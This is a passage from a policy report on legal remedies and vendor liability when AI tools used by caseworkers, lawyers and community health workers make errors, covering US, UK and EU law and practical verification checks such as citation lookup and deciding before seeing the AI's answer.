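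The claimant does not need to understand the technology to win. If an AI tool misread her payslip, she can show the payslip to the hearing officer, and she can look at the documents the agency will use. But the notice only has to give the agency's reason, so it may not mention a false AI flag. She can win her case without anyone discovering that the tool made the same mistake about others.

A claimant has much less protection if she relied on wrong advice. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder on a disability pension, asked government staff how much he could earn without losing it. They gave him a rule that Congress had since tightened. He took extra work and lost six months of his pension, nearly $4,000. The Supreme Court refused to order the government to pay, because only Congress can authorise payments from the Treasury. A claimant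 who got the same outdated answer from a government chatbot would presumably lose too. Some state courts are more forgiving when an official's mistake made someone miss a procedural step.

Advice from a charity's caseworker binds the government even less. If a mother applies for SNAP late because a caseworker repeated a chatbot's mistake, SNAP generally won't pay for the months before her application. Her only way to recover that money may be to sue the charity for negligence.

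Suing the state for damages is difficult but sometimes possible. In 2022, before the $20 million settlement, Michigan's Supreme Court allowed people falsely accused through MiDAS to seek damages for violations of the state constitution.

### Injured patients

A patient can't appeal against a wrong diagnosis. She can ask for a second opinion, but once she has been injured, money is usually the only legal remedy. To get compensation, she has to prove that the worker or clinic owed her reasonable care, fell below the expected standard and caused her injury. If a child would probably have died even with prompt treatment, the parents may get nothing. Some American states compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. English courts generally don't, although they do compensate people for a lost chance of winning a court case.

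The standard of care is uncertain for community health workers. A court might expect a worker with a few weeks' training only to follow her protocol and refer difficult cases. If a chatbot led her to attempt something beyond that, the patient could argue that she should have referred him. If the chatbot failed to mention a danger sign that her training didn't cover, she may not have been negligent, and the patient would then have to claim against whoever gave her the tool.

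Even a patient who proves negligence may be unable to collect damages. India's government treats ASHAs, who are community health workers, as volunteers who receive incentive payments, and few could afford to pay damages. Indian patients can often take medical complaints to consumer courts, which are cheaper than ordinary courts. But the Supreme Court of India ruled in 1995 that consumer courts can't hear complaints against clinics that treat everyone free of charge. In the United States, a federal law protects volunteers at nonprofits from most claims of ordinary negligence. It doesn't protect the nonprofits themselves, but some states limit what charities have to pay.

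Patients of many federally funded American health centres are better placed, because they can claim against the federal government, which can pay. They normally have to file an administrative claim within two years. A family that doesn't know a worker consulted a chatbot might miss that deadline.

### Correcting a record or contesting an automated decision

In the UK and the European Union, people can ask an organisation for the information it holds about them and have inaccuracies corrected. The organisation normally has a month to respond and can extend this in complicated cases. It must also tell anyone it shared the information with about the correction, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This duty could help a mother whose social work file contains a false statement that she talked about suicide, because the statement may already be in a report to a school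 or a court.

Councils can withhold social work records if disclosure would be likely to cause serious harm, so the affected person may never see an AI error in her record. If she disputes it, the council might keep the sentence and add her objection, especially if there is no longer a recording to check it against. A professional's opinion is even harder to remove, because a record can accurately state an opinion that turns out to be wrong. To get compensation, she has to show that a breach of data protection law caused her harm, which can include distress.

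Americans have narrower rights. They can ask most healthcare providers to amend a medical record, and the provider usually has 60 days to act. It can refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete, but the patient can then add a statement of disagreement. No general federal law gives the same right over a state's social work files.

European law also restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled on the case of a person who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender a low credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In February 2025 the same court ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible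 explanation of how such a system used their data.

The SCHUFA ruling could help a benefits claimant if eligibility workers almost always follow a risk score. She would need evidence of how often they depart from the score, which only the agency is likely to have. The ruling is less useful against a tool that drafts letters or case notes, because a draft is not a score that determines the result.

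The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make many more decisions automatically, but they must tell the person and let her comment on the decision, contest it and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data. These protections apply when a decision involves no "meaningful human involvement". A two-minute look at an AI recommendation may not count as meaningful, but to argue this, the person has to know that AI was used and how briefly a human checked its recommendation. UK courts can consider the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it.

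### A tenant told that she is too late

Suppose a tenant in Los Angeles receives an eviction lawsuit. Since January 2025, California has given tenants ten court days to respond, up from five. On the seventh court day she visits a housing charity, where a caseworker asks an AI tool how long she has to respond. The tool gives the old rule, so the caseworker tells her she has missed the deadline and should look for somewhere else to live. She files nothing, the landlord wins by default and the sheriff evicts her.

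She may never discover the mistake. Another adviser could spot it because the court papers state the correct deadline, but she has little reason to ask one. The court file won't mention the charity or its AI tool.

If she does find out, she can ask the court to cancel the judgment. California normally gives her up to six months, but she should act within days, because the court may be unable to return her flat once someone else lives there. If her lawyer had caused the default, the lawyer could admit fault in a sworn statement, and the court would generally have to cancel the judgment. Horvitz & Levy report that this protection covers even a lawyer's deliberate decision not to respond, as long as the client was not involved. Her adviser was not a lawyer, so she does not have this protection and has to persuade the judge that relying on the charity was reasonable.

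A judge might well agree with her. In a case reported in the New York Appellate Digest, a court accepted that people caring for a sick infant had reasonably relied on a family attorney's assurances. But courts decide such requests case by case, and she may need a lawyer to make her request.

Even if she succeeds, companies that check prospective tenants may continue to report the eviction, which could lead other landlords to reject her. Federal law lets her dispute the report, and the company usually has 30 days to investigate. She would need to send it the order cancelling the judgment, but she doesn't need to know about the AI tool.

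To recover money from the charity, she has to show that it was negligent and that a response on time would probably have saved her home. If she owed months of rent and had no defence, she would probably fail. Suppose instead that she had a good defence, the move cost her $12,000, and her chance of winning is 30%. A lawyer who takes a third of any damages would earn $1,200 on average, which is very little for a case that requires reconstructing the eviction trial. She could bring the claim herself in California's small claims court, which hears individuals' claims of up to $12,500, but she would have to prove what the caseworker told her.

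The charity's records might help if they include the question and the tool's answer. Without them, the caseworker may remember only that the tenant arrived too late. Learning about the AI tool would not change the tenant's basic negligence claim, but it could give her grounds to look at the company that sold the tool. If the tool was still using the five-day rule, the charity could also search for other tenants who got the same answer and contact them before their own six months ran out.

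## Can the company behind the AI be made to pay?

The company that sold the housing charity its tool probably has more money than the charity, but the tenant would find the company harder to sue. An injured patient has a better chance of getting compensation from the company behind an AI tool, especially in the European Union, where a new product liability law applies from 9 December 2026. People who lose benefits, a tenancy or an appeal have much weaker claims, because product liability law mainly covers bodily injury and damaged property.

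### No contract, and terms that leave the checking to the user

The tenant has no contract with the vendor, so she can't sue it for breach of contract, but that alone doesn't rule out other claims. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue a carmaker over a defective wheel although he had bought the car from a dealer. Courts now widely accept such claims for physical injuries. The tenant would have to show that the vendor was negligent or that its product was defective.

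The charity does have a contract, but the terms may favour the vendor. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, individual users had to evaluate the output, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. The company's liability was limited to the greater of $100 or the fees from the previous 12 months, so a caseworker who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240. Large buyers can sometimes negotiate an indemnity, a promise that the vendor will cover certain losses.

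A cap like this normally binds only the people who agreed to it, so it would not limit the tenant's own claim. The vendor could still use the terms as evidence that it warned the charity and that the charity accepted the job of checking.

### Blaming the person who didn't check

The vendor can also argue that the caseworker's failure to check was an intervening cause, a later event that breaks the link between the vendor's mistake and the loss. American courts generally ask whether that event was foreseeable. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost her forearm after a physician assistant injected an anti-nausea drug in a risky way, despite warnings on the label. The jury found the label inadequate and decided that no intervening cause had broken the link to her injury. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the verdict.

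A vendor would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a hurried worker's failure to check. Caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment missed most wrong suggestions, and the results are available to any vendor that sells to benefits advisers.

Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It applies to both the charity and the vendor, but they can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame each other. This helps the tenant little, because her opponents would probably blame a person anyway.

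### The learned intermediary doctrine

Drug companies have a more developed version of this argument. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug can usually meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctor. The doctor, unlike the company, knows the patient and can weigh the risks for her. If the doctor ignores an adequate warning, the patient's claim is against the doctor.

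An AI vendor could say the same about a solicitor, arguing that it warned him the tool invents cases, that he has professional training, and that only he knows the client's circumstances. It is uncertain whether courts would extend the doctrine to legal or benefits software.

The learned intermediary rule, which lets a manufacturer warn the professional instead of the patient, depends on a professional who can act on the warning. Courts have made an exception where no such professional was involved. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a baby developed polio after a nurse at a Texas public clinic gave the child an oral polio vaccine. The nurse had read the manufacturer's warning, but the clinic's nurses did not usually pass it on, and no doctor weighed the risks for each child. A federal appeals court held that the manufacturer should have made sure the warning reached the parents, because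 it had reason to know how such clinics gave out the vaccine.

The American Law Institute's influential 1998 summary of product liability law states a similar rule that a drug maker must warn patients directly if it has reason to know that their healthcare providers "will not be in a position to reduce the risks". An overloaded public defender seems to fit that description, and so does a health worker whose training doesn't cover the danger sign the tool left out. A vendor that advertises how much time its tool saves would find it especially hard to claim it expected users to check every line.

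The vendor's point that only the user knows the case is strong for some errors. If a caseworker doesn't mention that her client is disabled, the vendor has no way to find out. The point is much weaker for outdated deadlines and invented quotations, which are wrong for every client and can be fixed by the vendor once for all of them. The company that sold Howe the tool he used in *Farris* also runs a database of real decisions and could check quotations against it.

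A direct warning, the remedy in *Reyes*, would not help much here, though. A parent warned about a vaccine's risk can refuse it, but a tenant warned that her defence may contain AI errors is even less able to find them than her solicitor. She would do better to argue that the tool was badly designed, for example because it didn't check whether the cases it cited existed. The doctrine concerns warnings, so it doesn't generally protect a company from claims about bad design.

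### Is an AI answer a product?

In American law, a person injured by a defective product can often win without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Courts have been reluctant to apply this rule to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It accepted that pilots' navigation charts are products and that software might be one too.

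*Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) concerned an algorithm that helped New Jersey judges decide whom to release before trial, which is closer to the tools in this report. A mother sued the algorithm's developer after a man released under the system allegedly murdered her son. Another appeals court held that the algorithm was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because it provided information and recommendations.

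A more recent ruling went further towards treating AI as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to a chatbot. The federal judge let her product claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the distinction.

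Under that approach, a client should complain about the missing citation check rather than the wrong answer. That works for fabrications but is harder to apply to an omission, where the only defect may be a bad answer.

### Losses that are only financial

Even if the tool is a product, American courts generally don't let people recover purely financial losses through product liability, and they often restrict negligence claims for such losses too. One reason is that a careless statement can cost a huge number of strangers money. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a case about negligent accountants, Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

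An exception covers people who supply false information to a limited group they know will rely on it. A company that sells a tool only for SNAP advice knows fairly well who could be harmed. But courts have mostly applied this exception to business transactions, and the caseworker, not the claimant, reads and relies on the answer.

People who lost SNAP benefits therefore normally couldn't recover them from the vendor under product liability law, nor could the tenant recover the $12,000 in moving costs. Extra months in prison after a lost appeal are not a financial loss, but they usually aren't a bodily injury or property damage either, so product liability law wouldn't normally cover them.

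### The case against Michigan's contractors

*Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* is the nearest precedent for suing vendors over lost benefits. Claimants accused of fraud through MiDAS avoided the product and financial-loss problems by suing under a federal civil rights law. That law lets people sue those who use state power to violate their constitutional rights, and taking someone's money without a fair hearing can violate those rights.

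Patti Cahoo and others sued in March 2017. Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) lists three contractors and 19 agency staff among the defendants. SAS, whose software Nevada now uses on SNAP cases, was no longer a defendant by December 2020. The remaining contractors were FAST Enterprises, which had configured most of the system, and CSG Government Solutions, which had advised the agency and managed the project.

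The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* (2020) describes how the agency posted a questionnaire to Patti Jo Cahoo's online account and treated her failure to answer as fraud. It demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. Cahoo said she had not known about the questionnaire, though she admitted deleting some of the agency's emails.

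The contractors argued, with some justification, that the agency was responsible because it had set the rules. The agency gave FAST the decision rules to program, and the agency's own witnesses said that it alone controlled them. But CSG had recommended averaging people's income when neither they nor their employers provided usable figures. It also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. CSG wanted a human examiner to review the system's recommendations, but an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, so it would have been easier to agree with the system.

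In March 2021 Judge David Lawson refused to dismiss the claims against the two companies. He explained in the *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* that a contractor can be liable for an agency's decision if that decision was foreseeable. He relied on an earlier case in which a judge had followed a probation department's recommendation without investigating it. The appeals court in that case had called this a natural consequence of the recommendation, so the fact that the judge made the final decision did not protect the department.

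The same reasoning could help people harmed by AI tools whose suggestions busy workers routinely accept. The reasoning applied less easily to FAST, which may have had little influence over the agency's policies, but FAST had agreed that its letter templates would comply with the law. Lawson allowed the claims to continue but did not decide whether either company was liable.

A modern vendor could escape this kind of claim more easily. Lawson's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration* (2022) held that the companies could be sued as if they were part of the state because they were so entwined with the agency. Their employees worked alongside state staff, used state email addresses and answered to a state manager. A company that sells an agency an online subscription is much less entwined with it. If the buyer is a charity or a public defender's office, there may be no use of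 state power.

Lawson had also refused to let the claimants sue on behalf of everyone MiDAS had accused, and by June 2023 only four claimants were left. Sutton (2023), in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, ruled for the two remaining agency supervisors because the four had not shown a violation of clearly established law. That protection does not cover the contractors. They settled in January 2024, as Muyskens reports in *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*. By then the case had lasted nearly seven years, and no court had decided whether the companies owed anyone anything.

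Discrimination law has produced a clearer result. In *Louis v. SafeRent*, renters with housing vouchers sued a company whose scores landlords used to screen applicants, because they said the scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic voucher holders. The company objected that landlords made the decisions, but the court let the main claims proceed. In 2024 it approved a settlement of about $2.3 million, in which the company did not admit wrongdoing. A vendor can therefore end up paying for lost housing even when someone else made the decision, but discrimination law does not help a tenant whose charity used a tool that gave everyone the same wrong deadline.

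### The new European law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) removes several of these obstacles for people with physical injuries. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the date from 9 December.) Tools already on sale stay under the old rules, and it may be unclear whether a tool counts as new when its vendor replaces the underlying model.

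Software is expressly a product under the directive. The injured person needs no contract with the vendor, and the vendor can't use its terms to limit what it owes her. If a clinic worker fails to catch a defective tool's error, that doesn't reduce the vendor's liability to the patient, although the vendor may be able to recover a share from the clinic under national law.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. A patient could argue that a tool sold for community health workers has to be safe when used by someone with a few weeks' training.

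The patient normally has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier:

- If her claim is plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the case is so technically complex that she faces excessive difficulty, she may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

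The vendor can try to rebut these presumptions. It may also argue that a chatbot's wrong answer is information, not a defect in the software. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled against an Austrian woman who had left grated horseradish on her skin for hours because a newspaper's health tip said hours instead of minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. It is unclear how courts will apply that ruling to software that generates advice.

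The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of personal data files. According to its preamble, purely financial loss does not by itself trigger liability.

| Loss | Covered by the EU directive? | Covered by US product liability law? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient's injury from a missed danger sign | Yes, if a defect caused it | Possibly, if the court treats the tool as a product |
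| Lost benefits | No | Generally no |
| Lost appeal | No | Generally no |
| Distress over a false social work record | Only if it amounts to a medically recognised condition | Unlikely |

Claimants keep any other rights they have under national law. The UK no longer follows EU law, and its Consumer Protection Act 1987 also excludes purely financial loss. It is unclear whether the Act covers software without a physical form. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began reviewing the Act in 2025.

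A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have filled part of the gap. It would have let courts presume causation under some conditions and order AI providers to hand over evidence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. A parliamentary committee called it premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Governments seemed unlikely to agree on it, and the European Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025 (*Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, 2025).

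People who meet AI through a caseworker or lawyer probably lost little. The proposal's preamble excluded harm caused by a person who considered an AI system's advice and then acted on it, on the grounds that such harm was no harder to trace than usual.

The EU AI Act sets safety duties but does not itself create a right to compensation. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

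Tools that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits are generally high-risk, but a law centre's drafting tool generally isn't. Providers will have to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias. A breach of this duty could help an injured patient claim under the product liability directive, because a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. It would not help someone who lost only benefits to claim under the directive.

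### Who should be liable?

A common principle in the economics of law is that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. When the AI's error is an outdated rule or an invented case, that party is usually the vendor. It can correct the error for every customer at once, and it may be the only party that can see the same mistake recurring in hundreds of offices.

For errors that depend on the client's circumstances, the organization that deploys the AI is often better placed than the company behind it to take responsibility. The deployer chooses the tool and decides how many cases each worker handles, and the client knows to complain to it. This argument is strongest for a state agency, which can afford to pay and saves money when its staff work faster. It is weaker for a charity, which may lack the money and may have no control over how many people need its help.

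The main objection to liability is that it could price out small organisations. In the first section's invented example, AI errors that got past workers harmed 45 people out of 10,000. If each lost $5,000, full compensation would cost $225,000, or $22.50 per case. A law centre with 2,000 cases a year would owe $45,000, roughly the salary of a junior caseworker. If the vendor were liable instead, it would presumably try to recover much of the cost by raising its prices.

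Most of that cost would exist without liability, though. The 45 clients would pay the $225,000 themselves, and they can probably afford it least. Liability adds legal fees and insurance, which can be substantial when each claim is small and hard to prove.

The stronger objection is that vendors might stop serving these organisations. A vendor earns only a small subscription from a charity whose clients keep their homes because of its tool, but under full liability it would pay for every home lost through the tool's errors. The vendor could therefore have good reason to withdraw a tool that does much more good than harm. Vendors could also amend their terms to ban using general chatbots for benefits advice, but caseworkers might keep using them anyway.

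European law could even treat a small deployer as a manufacturer, because anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and puts it into service takes on the maker's liability. This might apply to a clinic that retrained a model on its own protocols. The law exempts free and open-source software if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

The fear that companies will withdraw has a precedent in vaccines. After a wave of lawsuits in the 1980s, two of the three American manufacturers of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough left the market. Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation fund, now financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Injured people usually have to claim from the fund before they can sue, and they don't need to prove to the fund that the manufacturer was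 at fault.

A levy on AI subscriptions could pay for something similar. The EU directive already lets governments use compensation schemes when nobody liable can be found or the liable company is insolvent, but only for the injuries and damage the directive covers. These schemes should preferably not use public money. A fund would spread the cost of a rare, large loss across thousands of offices. It would also give vendors less reason to fix their tools, unless companies with more errors paid a higher levy.

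A fund limited to AI errors would still require the tenant to discover that her caseworker had used AI. If the fund instead covered any seriously wrong advice from a publicly funded adviser, she would only have to prove that the advice was wrong and what she lost as a result. The broader fund would cost more because it would also cover human mistakes.

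## Which checks work when staff have little time?

Catching an error before it hurts someone is better than paying them afterwards from a compensation fund, but most of these workers don't have time for thorough checking. Automatic lookups take little staff time and catch most court cases that the AI invented. To find omissions and misread rules, someone usually has to redo part of the work, so a busy office has to choose which outputs to check this way.

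### What checking costs

The staff time that checking takes is

minutes per item × items per case × cases.

Suppose a legal aid lawyer uses AI to draft 75 briefs a year, each with 20 citations. Confirming that a cited case exists might take two minutes, or ten in total if the lawyer also reads enough of it to see whether it supports the argument. Both times are assumptions, because there seem to be no published measurements.

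| Check | Time per brief | Time per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each case exists | 40 minutes | 50 hours |
| Each case exists and supports the argument | 3 hours 20 minutes | 250 hours |

Thomson Reuters' *AI for Justice Program Year 1 Impact Report* says the company's AI tools save legal aid attorneys an average of about 250 hours a year. Thomson Reuters sells CoCounsel, the tool used in *Farris*, so it has an interest in a high figure. If the figure leaves out checking time, the full check would use up all the time saved.

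More generally, full checking removes the saving when

minutes per citation > minutes saved per brief ÷ citations per brief.

If the tool saves three hours on a brief with 20 citations, the limit is nine minutes per citation.

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that as AI makes lawyers more efficient, they need to verify more by hand, so its net value to them is often negligible. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that he has no solid new data and that lawyers can use AI for only some parts of a case. Both could be right. Yuvaraj's argument is strongest for legal research, because some of the time AI saves there is time a careful lawyer would have spent reading the cases.

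The argument is weaker for routine letters. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Demand Letter AI* (2025) describes a prototype for the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino that drafts letters asking landlords to accommodate a tenant's disability. The project team estimated that a lawyer needs two to three hours to write such a letter, but only 10 to 20 minutes to review a draft. Nobody had measured this in practice, but the estimate is plausible because the letters rely on the same few laws. The office can check a standard legal paragraph once and reuse it hundreds of times, which leaves mainly the client's facts to check in each letter.

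In the Colorado trial with unemployment staff, Magesh and colleagues found that the tool sped up some claims that were already quick. On complex claims, staff spent as much time editing its drafts as they saved on writing.

Checking only a few items takes less time but provides less reassurance in a long document. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) models this problem. In a simple version, each citation has a 2% chance of being wrong, the errors are independent, and a lawyer checks five citations and finds no errors. A brief with 20 citations still has a 26% chance of containing an error, and one with 40 has a 51% chance.

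### Looking up citations automatically

Each of the checks below catches some kinds of error and misses others.

| Check | Catches | Often misses | Staff time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citation lookup | Invented cases | Misdescribed cases, omissions | Minutes, plus false alarms |
| Source passage beside the answer | Misstated rules | Outdated sources, exceptions elsewhere | Reading each passage |
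| Warning | Little, on current evidence | Most errors | Almost none |
| Confidence score | Errors the model is unsure about | Confident errors | Seconds |
| Refusal to answer | Missing or contradictory facts | False facts that fit together | Finding the answer another way |
| Worker decides first | Errors and omissions she knows enough to notice | Gaps in her own knowledge | Up to the full time of the task |
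| Graded alerts | Serious errors the software recognises | Errors it misses or ranks as minor | Little, if alerts are rare |
| Second reader | Errors the first person missed | Errors both people make | Up to double |

Citation lookup is the most developed of these checks. The nonprofit Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* finds the citations in a block of text and searches for them in a database of 18 million. In LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025), a reviewer reports that a free checker caught the fake citations he gave it but rejected some valid ones because of differences in style. The checker doesn't cover statutes or regulations, so it would be little use to a benefits caseworker.

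A lookup can't catch misquoted real cases like those in *Farris*. A more ambitious check uses an AI agent to find and read each case. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested such agents on legal text containing errors, most of which the researchers had planted. The agent that found the most errors, which used GPT-5, caught 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misrepresented cases, but only 53% of wrong page numbers. It would probably have caught Howe's invented quotations, because the planted misquotations were harder to spot, differing from the originals by only a word or two.

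However, about 59% of this agent's flags were false alarms. Real briefs probably contain fewer errors than the test did, so a larger share of the flags would be false. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 was correct in 76% of its flags but found only 63% of the errors.

False alarms may be a bigger problem for poorer offices. Liu and colleagues gave the agents a free legal database that lacked some genuine cases. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25% of the genuine citations missing from the database, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%. A law centre that can't afford a commercial database would have to check these citations another way.

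Checking whether a particular page supports an argument is harder still. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested models by changing some of the page numbers in citations and giving the models the text of the cited page. The models caught 37–61% of the wrong pages in citations from court opinions and 52–83% in citations from briefs. On the court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 4% of valid citations but caught only 37% of the wrong pages. GPT-4o caught 61% but flagged 35% of valid citations. At that rate, a brief with 20 correct citations would produce about seven false alarms, which would take 70 minutes to clear at ten minutes each. Newer models may do better, and a wrong page number is not quite the same error as a misread ruling.

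### Showing the source

Gosciak and colleagues suggest that chatbots for caseworkers should quote the policy word for word so that users can verify the answer. They note that this works only if caseworkers have the time and motivation to read the quoted text.

The experimental evidence is mixed. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) found that people rated a chatbot's wrong statements about data as less accurate when the statements came with citations. But the dermatologists described earlier usually abandoned a correct answer when they thought a source supported the model's wrong one. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, found that misleading AI explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy and correct ones did not significantly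 improve it.

These results suggest showing workers the source's own words rather than the model's account of them. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) also supports this, reporting that one AI research system had a mistake rate of 3.8% in extracts from single documents, compared with 70.8% in notes that combined several documents.

An exact quotation can still mislead if the rule is out of date or has exceptions. If a tool quoted California's old five-day deadline for responding to an eviction lawsuit, the tenant's caseworker would have more reason to believe it because the wording is exact. The quoted passage should therefore show when the rule was last updated, and the worker still needs to look for exceptions.

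### Warnings, confidence scores and refusals

Warnings take almost no effort to add, which may explain why they are so common. But *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which they failed. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests this may be because people stop noticing a message that appears beside every answer, and because some take an admission of fallibility as a sign of honesty. Gosciak and colleagues add that warnings could make workers distrust correct answers too.

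Confidence scores vary from one answer to the next, so in principle workers can use them to decide which answers to check. This helps only if scores are lower when the model is wrong. If a wrong deadline has a high score, a worker relying on the score would not check it. Gosciak and colleagues cite research in which scores improved trust but did not necessarily improve accuracy, because people and models made similar mistakes.

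Refusing to answer is safer when the client's facts contradict each other. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) tested models on tax problems containing contradictory facts. The models ignored the contradictions and answered confidently when asked for a solution, but reported them when asked to check the same facts. A tool can therefore run this check first and refuse to continue if it finds a problem, which requires one extra request to the model.

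The same method might help a caseworker whose client gave two different figures for her income, though the study did not test benefits questions. It would not help if the client gave one wrong figure consistently. Each refusal also leaves the worker to find the answer herself, so an office short of time may be tempted to switch the check off.

### Asking the worker to decide first

A worker who forms her own view before seeing the AI's answer has something to compare it with. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that shows why this might matter. Radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they thought came from an AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

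*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of 77 people who used a chatbot containing planted misinformation. Those who relied on it most tended to skip understanding the task and to paste in whole paragraphs. They may have been less careful people, so this doesn't prove that thinking first would have protected them. The dermatologists did answer first and resisted wrong advice fairly well, but their expertise may explain that.

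Deciding first, before opening the AI draft, is one of the few checks that can reveal an omission. If a housing solicitor has already noted that the landlord served a defective notice, she will see that the draft doesn't mention it. Instead of writing the whole defence first, she could spend two minutes writing down the deadline, the client's best argument and the most serious risk. This shorter version is untested, and it can't help with a rule she has never heard of. For hard benefits questions, looking up the rule would be more useful.

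### Alerts and second readers

An alert that interrupts only for serious problems takes less attention than a comment on every line. Clinicians at Penda's clinics in Nairobi made fewer errors with this design, but it has not been shown to benefit patients. A legal tool could likewise interrupt the lawyer when it can't find a case or quotation, and list doubtful page numbers to check later. How much staff time the alerts take depends on how many are false.

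A second reader takes more staff time and can miss the same error as the first. For example, the team manager who signed off the Victorian report about the doll missed the error in it.

A second reader would probably catch more of the AI's errors if she answered the question without seeing the AI's answer. Results on the easy questions in the Los Angeles experiment suggest she might contradict about 75% of the errors, compared with 30% if she saw the AI's answer. She would also disagree with about a quarter of the AI's correct answers, and the office would have to look those up. On hard questions the advantage nearly disappears, because unaided caseworkers seldom know the answer. These figures are only a rough guide, because the experiment did not test pairs of caseworkers.

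### Sorting work by stakes and reversibility

An office that can't check everything fully should choose between a light and a full check based on how much harm an error could do and whether someone could reverse it in time. A light check means reading the output once for sense and correcting obvious mistakes. A full check means comparing every important fact and rule with its source and looking for what is missing. If the office has no time for a full check, it should do high-stakes work without AI.

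| Field | Light check | Full check or no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civil legal aid | Translating a general leaflet on tenants' rights | The deadline to respond to an eviction claim |
| Criminal defence | A rough index of a trial transcript | Quotations from witnesses or cases in an appeal brief |
| Benefits | A first draft of a list of documents to bring | Denying a claim, or telling someone she doesn't qualify |
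| Social work | A draft invitation to a meeting | An assessment of the risk to a child |
| Community health | Translating general advice on handwashing | A drug dose, or a decision not to refer a sick child |

Sorting AI outputs by how much checking they need can save a lot of time. Suppose an office produces 1,000 outputs a month, and a full check takes 20 minutes while a light one takes two. Fully checking every output would take about 333 hours. If only 100 need a full check and the rest get a light one, the total falls to about 63 hours.

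It makes more sense to sort AI outputs by what someone will do with them than by type of task, which is a poor guide to the stakes. According to Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap*, the legal aid staff in Chien and Kim's trial kept mostly to "lower risk" uses, such as summaries, translations, first drafts and preliminary legal research. But a mistranslated date on a court notice could lead to a client losing her home. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) explains that New York's courts consider general-purpose AI unsuitable for legal research and treat transcription as less sensitive. In social work, though, a transcription tool can falsely record that a mother has suicidal thoughts.

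Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers perhaps shouldn't use chatbots for the most consequential questions, such as eligibility. This would prevent some serious errors but also deprive some clients of a correct answer, especially on hard questions. A better rule might be to let caseworkers use the chatbot to find the relevant policy, but require them to read the policy before telling a client they don't qualify.

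Workers could apply the same rule to any answer that leads a client to do nothing, such as "you are too late" or "your child doesn't need a clinic", because nobody else is likely to correct it.

### What professional rules require

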